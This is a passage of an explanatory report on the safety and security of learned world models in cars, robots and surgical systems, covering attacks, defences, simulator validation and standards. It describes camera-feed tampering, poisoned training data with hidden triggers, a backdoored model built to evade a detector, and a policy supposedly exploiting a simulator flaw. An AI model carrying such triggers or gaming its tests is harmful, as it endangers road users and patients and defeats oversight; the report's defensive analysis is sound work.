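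In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small physical robot arm that puts a pen in a cup, a carrot in a bowl and one bowl on another. When they digitally altered its camera feed, the arm failed all ten attempts at each task. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. A real attacker would need access to the signal between the camera and the model. In simulation, the same method reduced one model's success rate from 92% to zero, but two models of different design still succeeded 87% and 89% of the time. Architecture matters, but one example of each design is too few to say which is safest.

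Wang and colleagues also describe physical trials in which objects placed near a parked vehicle misled a predictor that used real lidar data. The planned path changed, but no car drove the new path. *BadWAM* includes no physical trials because its researchers could not limit in advance what the robot might do.

None of these experiments involved a car, aircraft or medical device in service. Most also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which an outsider would not normally have for a carmaker's private software. Secrecy may offer less protection if developers build on public models, as Rathbun and colleagues expect many to do because training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end processors. Conventional car software has already proved vulnerable. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million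 vehicles.

### Control of data and updates

The most basic defence is to know where the data came from. Wang and colleagues recommend recording the source of every training item, every change made to it and the model versions that used it. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the developer can then trace and withdraw the affected models, but the records do not show which supplier is malicious. Discarding all unusual data would be a poor way to remove poisoned items, because it would also remove examples of emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians. Researchers have developed general methods for finding poisoned data, but none that Wang and colleagues review was designed for a complete system that acts on a world model's predictions.

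Tampering is especially hard to detect by inspecting the data when the harm appears only later. Rathbun and colleagues altered recordings so that they still showed safe behaviour, and the dangerous behaviour appeared only after a world model had processed them. The researchers found that existing filters on the model's output were unreliable or completely ineffective.

A digital signature on an update shows that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This stops an intruder from substituting different weights on the way from the developer to the machine, as long as the key remains secret and the machine checks the signature. It does not protect against a trigger that was in the weights before the developer signed them. The tampered models in the VaViM and walking-robot experiments could all have carried valid signatures.

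Riaño and colleagues got disappointing results from retraining a suspect model on clean data. After moderate retraining, the walking robot scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. More aggressive retraining brought those scores to 670 and 648, removing the trigger's effect but also nearly a third of the robot's normal performance. A developer with reason to distrust a model would probably do better to start again from one with a known history.

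### Cross-checks between sensors

Altering a camera feed does not change the radar readings, so a separate program can compare the two. If the camera shows a clear road but the radar detects a surface 10 m ahead, the program can slow the car. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that sensor readings agree in time and geometry before combining them, and measuring both the faults these checks miss and the good readings they reject.

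A second sensor is not enough on its own. The robot arm in Wu and colleagues' experiment had a second camera on its wrist. Nobody altered that camera's picture, but the arm still failed every time. Its model took in both pictures together and had no separate step to compare them. A cross-check needs its own program, and preferably its own way to stop the machine.

The rider was visible in the input images and disappeared only from the forecast, so it may also help to keep emergency braking separate from the forecast. The planted trigger alone should not disable a brake that measures the present distance to the nearest surface, because that brake would not use the forecast. This is an inference from the design, since Shuai and colleagues did not test such a brake.

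A system can also compare its forecasts with later observations, but Riaño and colleagues point out that a planner can do this only after taking the first affected action. Even with a perfect alarm, a controller must still act, so it needs a fallback that does not rely on the suspect input.

### Tests against an attacker who adapts

A defence may work well against the attacks its developers anticipated but fail once an attacker studies it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly.

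Riaño and colleagues tested a detector on a tampered world model, and it perfectly separated inputs containing the trigger from ordinary ones. They then built a tampered model designed to evade the detector. The detector's score fell from 1.00 to 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.5), and the attack still succeeded in 96% of the runs in which the trigger appeared.

Wu and colleagues built a guard that limits how strongly unusual parts of an image can influence the action. In simulation, it raised the success rate under attack from about 1% to 87.5% and left the rate without an attack at 93.5%. A broader version cut the success rate without an attack to 53%. They tested the guard only against fixed attacks that were not designed to get around it, so 87.5% is best read as an upper estimate. Parmar trained the small test model on altered inputs, which reduced their effect by 59.5%.

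An assessor should ask what the testers knew about the defence and how hard they tried to defeat it. A test by people with full knowledge of the defence is much stronger evidence than a long list of old attacks that the defence stops, but the test still covers only the attacks those people thought of.

### Joining the security and safety arguments

The car industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Companies use it alongside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what needs protection, work out what harm tampering could cause, trace the possible attacks, and rate how feasible each one is. For the left turn, they might list the predictor's weights, with a collision on the crossing as the harm. Safety engineers rate the severity of such collisions under ISO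 26262, and the security team can use the same scale. ISO 26262 also requires the company to keep the two groups in communication.

The feasibility rating runs from very low to high and can reflect the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. It isn't a probability, so engineers cannot use it in the calculation that produced the limit of 5 in 100,000. Instead, they can make the safety claim conditional on security. The safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, claims that the guard catches 99% of the predictor's accidental misses, provided that nobody has altered its software or its sensor signal. The security argument then has to support that condition.

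The condition may cease to hold after the car goes on sale, for example if someone steals the weights and uses them to develop an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore requires companies to keep monitoring for new vulnerabilities. It does not prescribe particular technical solutions, and it contains no method for finding a hidden trigger in a neural network. A company can follow the whole standard and still be unable to show that a model it bought has no trigger.

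The two arguments can also conflict. A newly discovered vulnerability needs an update within days, but a changed predictor needs new safety evidence, which may take much longer to collect. Fallbacks also need to be checked against both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Stopping when the camera and radar disagree may be sensible after an accidental fault, but it also lets anyone who can make them disagree stop the car in a motorway lane.

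## When can a learned world model serve as test evidence?

Testers can stage only a small share of the situations that a car or robot will meet, and some are too dangerous to stage. Many developers therefore use a world model to generate tests, but a wrong prediction can let a dangerous system pass.

### Waymo's generated roads

In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes for testing its driving software. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Further training adapted the model to driving and enabled it to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) in the format of Waymo's own sensors, alongside camera images.

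Engineers can supply driving actions, and the generated road scene changes in response. They can also rearrange the lanes, traffic signals and other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data. Since an ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, the model has to infer the lidar readings.

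Waymo describes using its world model to check whether its car could safely have gone ahead in a situation where it actually yielded. A recording isn't enough to determine this, and older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the car strays too far from the original route. Waymo shows that its model's images stay realistic in such cases. But whether the car could safely have gone ahead depends on whether the other driver would have braked, and realistic images of that driver's car are not evidence of what the driver would have done.

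Waymo's announcement contains dozens of clips and no accuracy figures. Waymo does not report how inaccurate the generated lidar distances are, how often objects vanish, or whether its software makes the same decisions in a generated scene as in the real one. It could measure all of this for everyday traffic, since its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles by then. It has almost no real data to compare with the generated tornado and elephant scenes, and such scenes are a main reason for having the model. Snow is an intermediate case. Generated snow can test whether the software recognises a snow-covered lane, but Waymo does not explain in the announcement how the simulation calculates how far a car slides.

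### Robots in generated video

Robot researchers have published the kind of comparison that Waymo's announcement lacks. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to produce video that follows a two-armed robot's commanded movements. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag. Each test started from real camera images and ran for eight seconds, and people judged from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded. Across the whole study, the team checked its predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

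The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, extra toys or new backgrounds, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that the best policy would suffer least from extra toys, more from a new background, and most from having to handle an unfamiliar object. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

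*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues) uses a vision-language model to judge the videos, so no person has to watch them. According to PaperNotes' summary of the published version, three policies that succeeded in 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6% of real trials scored 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4% in the simulator. The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials, but only the third policy clearly differs from the others. With 170 real trials per policy, the gap of 1.5 percentage points between the two weaker policies could easily be chance, so the real trials don't establish which of them is better.

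*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the success rates of surgical policies in a learned simulator with their success rates on a real robot. The simulator was Nvidia's Cosmos video model, adapted with recordings from a da Vinci research robot. The researchers tested three policies, each at two stages of training. On the real robot, each of these six versions attempted four suturing tasks on a practice pad ten times each, for 240 attempts in total. The researchers repeated every attempt three times in the simulator, starting from the same first camera image. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people judged the videos and 0.76 when a trained classifier did. The simulated success rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. In a typical error, the simulator showed the needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it.

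They also tried one policy on clipping and cutting the duct of pig gallbladders. It succeeded in seven of nine real attempts and eight of nine simulated ones. The agreement is encouraging, but seven successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate from 40% to 97%.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A developer choosing which of eight policies to try on a real robot needs only a ranking. A safety requirement limits how often one system may fail, and a simulator can rank systems perfectly while getting every failure rate wrong. Suppose three policies fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of real attempts, and a simulator gives 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The ranking is right and the correlation is exactly 1, but every failure rate is a hundred times too low. The ranking and correlation are also perfect for any simulator whose results are a + b times the real ones, as long as b is positive.

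The first version of *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's movements and compared the world model's estimated success rates with those from a hand-built simulator. At three levels of noise, the policy succeeded in 9%, 6% and 0% of attempts in the simulator, while the world model's estimates were 50%, 28% and 12%. The estimates were in the correct order and had a correlation of 0.96 with the simulator's results, but they were far too high. Without the noise, the world model underestimated the success rate, at 69% instead of 91%, so a single correction factor would not fix its estimates. *WorldGym* suggests that the model tends to predict false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data, which makes it poorly suited to testing unusual behaviour.

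Zbinden and colleagues found that a simulator can become much more biased and still rank policies almost as well. When they trained a version of their simulator without recordings of failed attempts, it overestimated success rates by 32.5 percentage points instead of 14. Its ranking error, which is zero for a perfect ranking and grows with the real gap between wrongly ordered policies, rose only from 0.129 to 0.146.

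These studies also measure accuracy on a much coarser scale than safety requirements use. The predictor in the left-turn example may miss at most 5 in 100,000 hidden pedestrians. A simulator with an error of one percentage point would be off by 200 times that limit. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a report by Runway, which makes video models, gives a correlation of 0.95 across eight policies and 1,450 simulated runs. That is very good for choosing between policies, but it provides practically no evidence about failures that occur once in 20,000 attempts.

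Even the rankings may not carry over to new systems. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. For example, a policy could learn to leave its gripper slightly off target because needles in the simulator snap into place. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a simulator reliable for evaluating policies. They joined 324,000 generated video segments from a public competition into episodes of 20 to 30 segments and had people score the results against real robot runs. Reliability depended more on whether the simulator followed the robot's commands faithfully over a whole episode than on short-term visual realism.

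### A failure that the simulator leaves out

Suppose a car misses 3 in 100,000 hidden pedestrians for reasons that a simulator reproduces, such as dark clothing at dusk. Glare from a low sun also affects the real camera in 1% of encounters, and the car misses 2% of the pedestrians in those encounters. This adds 20 misses in 100,000, for a total of 23, nearly five times the limit. The simulator renders sunsets realistically but doesn't reproduce the effect of glare on the camera, so the car misses only 3 in 100,000 in simulation and passes.

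More simulation makes the wrong answer look more certain. After a million simulated encounters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.3 misses per 100,000 encounters. After 100 million, it runs from 2.9 to 3.1. The interval covers only the chance variation between runs, and glare is missing from all of them.

Real tests would expose the problem fairly quickly. In ordinary driving, 15,000 encounters would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss caused by glare. If testers staged the encounters when the sun was low, 150 would give the same chance. But they would have to suspect glare first, and testing in a simulator that doesn't reproduce it would give them no reason to.

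The judge can also miss a failure. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reruns the WorldGym tests in five world models and, following WorldGym's released code, shows the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each attempt. Three frames may be enough to decide whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but they would not show a gripper that struck somebody's hand at frame 10 and had moved away by frame 20.

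A failure that does appear in a simulator is much more useful, because testers can check it. The Gemini Robotics Team used Veo to search for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Even a mediocre simulator is useful for this kind of search, since a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary experiment. If the search finds nothing, however, the robot may be safe or the simulator may have missed a failure. Similarly, if the car drives into Waymo's simulated elephant, engineers have something to investigate, but if it stops, they have learned little about how it would respond to a real one.

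### When the simulator shares the system's mistakes

An omission in a world model is especially hard to notice if the system under test has the same gap. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model learns to drive too fast on wet roads. If the developer then tests the car in the same model, the car scores well because it doesn't skid in the simulation.

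Separate models can share a gap too. In the surgical experiment, the policies and the simulator learned from the same collection of suturing recordings. If it contained no bent needles, the policies would not have learned to handle them and the simulator would not have learned to generate them. Zbinden and colleagues could still discover shared errors because they also ran every policy on a real robot, a check that a developer who tested only in the simulator would lack. Similar architectures may make shared errors more likely, for instance if the simulator and the driving software compress images in the same way and both lose a distant cyclist.

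Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the simulator different data, or by using equations for the parts that physics describes well. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a hybrid in which a learned model, OmniDreams, generates the sensor data, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and the physics. In such a design, the conventional simulator calculates skidding and stopping distance using a tyre model that engineers can compare with measurements, though the generated images can still be wrong.

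But full independence can mean giving up the most useful simulator. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is often the manufacturer's own, because it reproduces the product's sensors and known weaknesses. A public agency that relies on it when buying a self-driving shuttle may depend on the seller to judge the vehicle as well as build it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that outsiders both run the evaluation and choose the test conditions. This seems right, because a manufacturer that chooses the conditions can avoid the product's weaknesses without altering any results.

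### How a simulation earns acceptance

Engineers have relied on simulation for decades and have standards for deciding when to trust it. NASA wrote its standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam with a tool calibrated on pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The piece that struck the wing was hundreds of times larger. The tool predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the tool usually overestimated damage. Nobody knew how to interpret its output so far outside the calibrated range. Under the standard, engineers rate a simulation on several factors, including verification, validation, the origin of its data and the uncertainty of its results.

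Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models of medical devices, a model needs more supporting evidence the more it influences a decision and the more harm a wrong decision could do. A generated video needs little evidence if it helps a developer choose which of two surgical policies to try on a practice pad, but a great deal if it replaces the practice pad.

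Under both standards, engineers start by defining the use. For the left turn, it might be to estimate how often the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, in dry daylight, at up to 10 m/s. Next they verify the software by checking that it computes what its designers intended. If the software solves equations, they can compare the output with a known solution or halve the time step and see whether the answer changes. A video generator has no equations to solve, so they can only verify things such as whether the camera and lidar data are synchronised and whether a braking command arrives in the right units.

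They then validate the simulation by comparing it with reality, on cases that played no part in building it. From this comparison they quantify the error, and they state the limits within which the comparison holds. One way to use the measured error is to run n trials both in the simulator and in reality, and correct the simulated failure rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate + (missed − invented)/n.

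Suppose the simulated failure rate is 20% after thousands of runs. In 200 trials run both in simulation and in reality, the simulator showed 36 real failures as successes and 8 real successes as failures. The corrected failure rate is 20% + 28/200 = 34%, give or take about 6.2 percentage points. The 200 real trials alone would give a margin of about 6.6 points. The thousands of simulated runs improved the estimate only as much as about 24 extra real trials would have, because simulated and real outcomes differed in more than a fifth of the pairs. Apurva Badithela and colleagues (2025) did somewhat better with a more refined method and a physics simulator, needing 20 to 25% fewer robot trials.

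The correction does not reduce the amount of real-world testing needed when failures are rare. To show that the simulator misses real failures in at most 5 in 100,000 encounters, testers would need as many real encounters as they would need to test the car directly.

Engineers who simulate with equations can often avoid this by validating the parts. Braking on wet asphalt and noise in a radar signal are common enough to measure quickly, and well-tested physics describes how such parts combine. Engineers may still overlook a part, but this approach lets evidence from everyday conditions support a prediction about a rare one. A video generator, however, has few separate parts to measure.

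### How virtual patients replaced animals

The best-known success of this approach in medicine is the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua developed for type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Until then, researchers had to show that a new control algorithm worked in animals before they could try it on people.

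The simulator consists of equations for how glucose passes through the stomach and gut into the blood and how insulin acts on it. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, it also reproduces the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps. Each of the 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) is a set of values for the equations' parameters, drawn from distributions that describe people with diabetes. A developer can connect any control algorithm and give the patients any meals. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating 24 hours takes less than two seconds.

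The FDA accepted the simulator as a replacement for tests in animals, but not for trials in people. Animals are themselves imperfect models of people and do not show how much human patients differ from one another. *Diabetes Technology* states that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients, and that the simulator serves to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. An algorithm that passed in simulation next went to a small trial under medical supervision, where staff could intervene if it performed poorly.

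According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator also left out how a person's response to insulin varies over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. The same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, so an algorithm that gave too little insulin every morning could have passed. The 2017 version added both effects, and its developers calibrated it with measurements from people who had eaten meals containing chemical tracers.

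Because the simulator consists of equations, its users could see what was missing and state it. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* uses an earlier version, lists the missing daily rhythm as a numbered assumption, and warns that it limits the results for several meals in a row. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the later update as extending the simulator's domain of validity from single meals to several. It would be hard to state a video generator's domain of validity in a comparable way.

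| | UVA/Padova simulator | Video generator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | Equations with parameters estimated from people | Patterns in recorded video |
| Range of cases | 300 virtual patients meant to span the known variation | Whatever the training data and the prompt produce, with unknown frequencies |
| Finding an omission | Read the equations, compare with measurements | Compare with measurements |
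| Repairing an omission | Add an equation and calibrate it | Add recordings, retrain and recheck the rest |
| Best-supported use | Replacing animal trials before supervised trials in people | Comparing policies and searching for failures before tests on hardware |

Zbinden and colleagues turned to video because existing surgical simulators reproduce soft tissue poorly and require someone to specify the properties of every material. A learned model that is roughly right about tissue may be more useful than an explicit one that is wrong. But the FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations, which draws on ASME V&V 40, covers models built on physics or physiology and leaves out purely data-driven ones. A company with a learned surgical simulator therefore cannot simply follow the regulatory path used for the UVA/Padova simulator.

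### Rules for virtual tests of cars

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the credibility framework covers simulation, test tracks and road tests. Manufacturers have to use all three, so they cannot rely on simulation alone.

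A proposal dated 10 June, shortly before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A 2022 EU regulation on automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, already contains criteria for judging results from virtual tools, and they cover mostly the same topics as NASA's standard. How strictly authorities apply the UN criteria will depend partly on a separate guidance document, which was still in draft when the forum voted, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

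Requiring documentation of a tool's scope and limitations is reasonable, but it suits some tools much better than others. The maker of a braking model can list the road surfaces and speeds for which the model has been checked. Waymo writes that its world model can generate "virtually any scene", but the scope that matters for a test is the set of scenes in which the software under test would behave as it would on a real road. For most of the scenes the model can generate, nobody has measured whether the software would do so.

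Zhang and colleagues argue that this matching deserves oversight of its own. Existing AI policy mostly concerns what a system generates and what it is allowed to do. World models also raise the question of whether the learned environment is valid, because an error in it passes unnoticed to every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it. They describe such an error as "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". They also conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, runs a company that sells world models, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. Until better methods exist, they want current safety rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

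Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the argument into duties for whoever deploys a system. Before relying on a learned environment, the deployer must validate it for the intended use, not just for the type of model. The same generator may therefore need no validation for a film and a great deal for a surgical robot. The deployer must also establish where the simulation stops being reliable and name somebody who can halt deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. These duties don't include a method for measuring validity, so they depend on the science that Zhang and colleagues find missing. One further duty is already practical, which is to record which simulator version was in use. If somebody later finds that a version never simulated camera glare, the company can then trace which approvals relied on it.

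## What do standards and regulators accept?

A company can trace which approvals relied on a faulty simulator only if someone recorded the evidence behind each approval. Certification has required such records for conventional software for decades. The developer has to show how the program follows from its safety requirements, and an assessor checks the reasoning. Regulators seldom test the program themselves. For a trained model, several steps of the reasoning are missing, and each industry is filling the gaps differently.

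### How ordinary software gets approved

Suppose an emergency brake must act whenever an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. Engineers trace this requirement to a part of the design, to lines of code and to tests. They also trace every line of code back to a requirement. In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the developer has to show that the specification fulfils the requirements and that the program fulfils the specification. Any part of the program that doesn't serve a requirement must be harmless.

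Safety standards require more work when a failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software since 2011, sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, and 26 for Level D, whose failure would have minor effects. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a brake acts when an obstacle is close and the car is moving, or when the driver presses a button. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. ISO 26262 grades car functions from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. IEC 61508, for industrial equipment, has four safety integrity levels.

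Assessors infer that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours from their confidence that few faults remain, because nobody measures whether it meets that rate. The record supports this inference, at least for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, even though verification consists mostly of code reviews, automated code analysis and tests. The accidents resulted from flaws in the requirements, as in the 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

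### Where a trained model does not fit

The first obstacle is that training data takes the place of a written specification. The National Academies consider training data always incomplete as a specification, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

The design is also unreadable. A neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every image, so one picture of an empty road can execute all its code. Developers therefore learn almost nothing from the coverage tests that are informative for the brake. Nor can they trace a particular weight to a requirement. The problem is worse for world models, because a model that predicts whole scenes has learned a great deal beyond its requirements, and the developer cannot easily show that all of it is harmless.

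Finally, a trained model can cause harm without malfunctioning, so checking for departures from the design may not reveal the problem. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) sorted these difficulties into seven challenges, including specifiability, verifiability and data quality. Their group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways. They considered only models that finish learning from labelled examples before entering service, and much of the later work on standards has kept that limit.

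A developer cannot avoid these difficulties by having a world model certified once and selling it to everybody. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the software's hazards depend on the system around it.

### Roads

ISO 26262 contains nothing specific to machine learning, and ISO 21448 covers it only briefly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of this gap by setting out a safety process for AI in vehicles, from requirements through training data to monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address, including machine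 learning and prediction. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 sets a maximum error rate, and both are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them.

Binding international rules on automated driving are close. The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two texts, because two treaties govern vehicle rules. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States and China. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News's estimate that the rules would enter into force in about a month was therefore wrong for Regulation 185.

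Under the new UNECE rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the car's life. It must also present a safety case, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle and keep monitoring the cars in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* record that the drafts rely more on these elements than on fixed pass/fail tests.

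This approach leaves room for learned predictors, since no fixed test could cover everything a predictor has to do. It also relies heavily on the skill of the authority that reads the safety case, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to make their decisions more consistent. China has chosen to add its own, more detailed provisions.

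Monitoring in service depends on choosing the right warning signs. The European Commission tested some on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both are useful indicators for rear-end crashes, but in the left turn past a parked van, neither would show a problem until the pedestrian came into view. A manufacturer would have to count something else, such as how often the car took the turn at speed with part of the crossing hidden.

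Most world models already in customers' cars come under rules for driver assistance rather than automated driving. In countries that apply UN rules, Regulation 171 covers these systems, and the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers can therefore put a world model in hundreds of thousands of cars without having to show that it could drive safely unsupervised.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union, and its current version dates from March 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global rules, partly to decide what they might mean for domestic policy. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and on roadworks,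 the situation that led to Waymo's freeway recalls. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Aircraft

DO-178C has no objectives for training data. The ACAS X collision-avoidance system did not need such objectives, because the software that reads its precomputed table in flight is ordinary code. Replacing the table with a neural network would remove this advantage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 works in a team with one, and Level 3 acts largely on its own. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first guidance, which covered only Level 1. A 2024 edition added Level 2, and in November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, which also cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA plans a further proposal to adapt the rules to particular parts of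 aviation.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first version focuses on models trained with labelled data and then frozen. A small network that predicts another aircraft's path could fit this description. A large video model trained on unlabelled recordings would fit less well, and a model that kept learning in flight would not fit.

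### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on results in patients than on an account of why the software works. In the Control-IQ trial, 112 people used the new insulin pump system for six months, or about 490,000 hours in total. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the rule of three would have shown only that serious failures happen at most about six times per million hours. That upper limit is thousands of times higher than the target failure rate for an airliner. Accepting such evidence can still be reasonable, because diabetes is dangerous with any treatment and the pump has separate dose limits.

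The FDA also has the most developed approach to retraining. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

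For example, the maker of a glucose predictor might plan to retrain it every year on data from newer sensors, without changing its purpose. The plan would specify the groups of patients to test, the largest error allowed at low glucose, and what happens if the new version fails. If the company later wanted the predictor to dose insulin for pregnant patients, it would generally have to apply again. The arrangement works well when the developer knows in advance what will change, but it helps much less when an accident shows that the predictor needs an entirely different input.

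### Industrial equipment and the EU AI Act

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its only direct advice on AI is about fault correction, for which it does not recommend AI above the lowest integrity level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a supplement from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional measures, and nobody yet knows what measures would be sufficient for the third. A large video model in sole control of a press or a robot would probably belong to the third class. Because the supplement is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a company could certify against. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide them.

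The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. Under the revised timetable, they apply to listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic management or the electricity supply, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly, through later rules under vehicle and aviation law.

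### No rules for world models by name

None of these standards and laws sets requirements specifically for world models. The closest current work is a proposal on end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan submitted it to the UN group in October 2026. Japan's concerns include how to reproduce such a system's behaviour and how to find the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first step is to identify the issues, and amendments would come last, so specific requirements are probably some way off.

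A world model that runs in a driverless car is software and part of the driving system, so the general rules apply to it. But some questions arise only for a model that predicts the results of actions. Does it respond correctly when the planner evaluates an unusual action? How fast does its error grow along a rollout? Are its forecasts still accurate for the plans that the planner selects? For now, these questions become requirements only if the developer writes them into the safety case or an assessor insists on them.

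### A safety case, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known method for building a safety case around a learned component. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. The top claim is that the component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment. Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those claims. Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, with assumptions attached to the claims that depend on them.

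*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a stop-sign detector. The right-hand column of the table applies the same stages to the left-turn predictor, using the illustrative figures from earlier sections.

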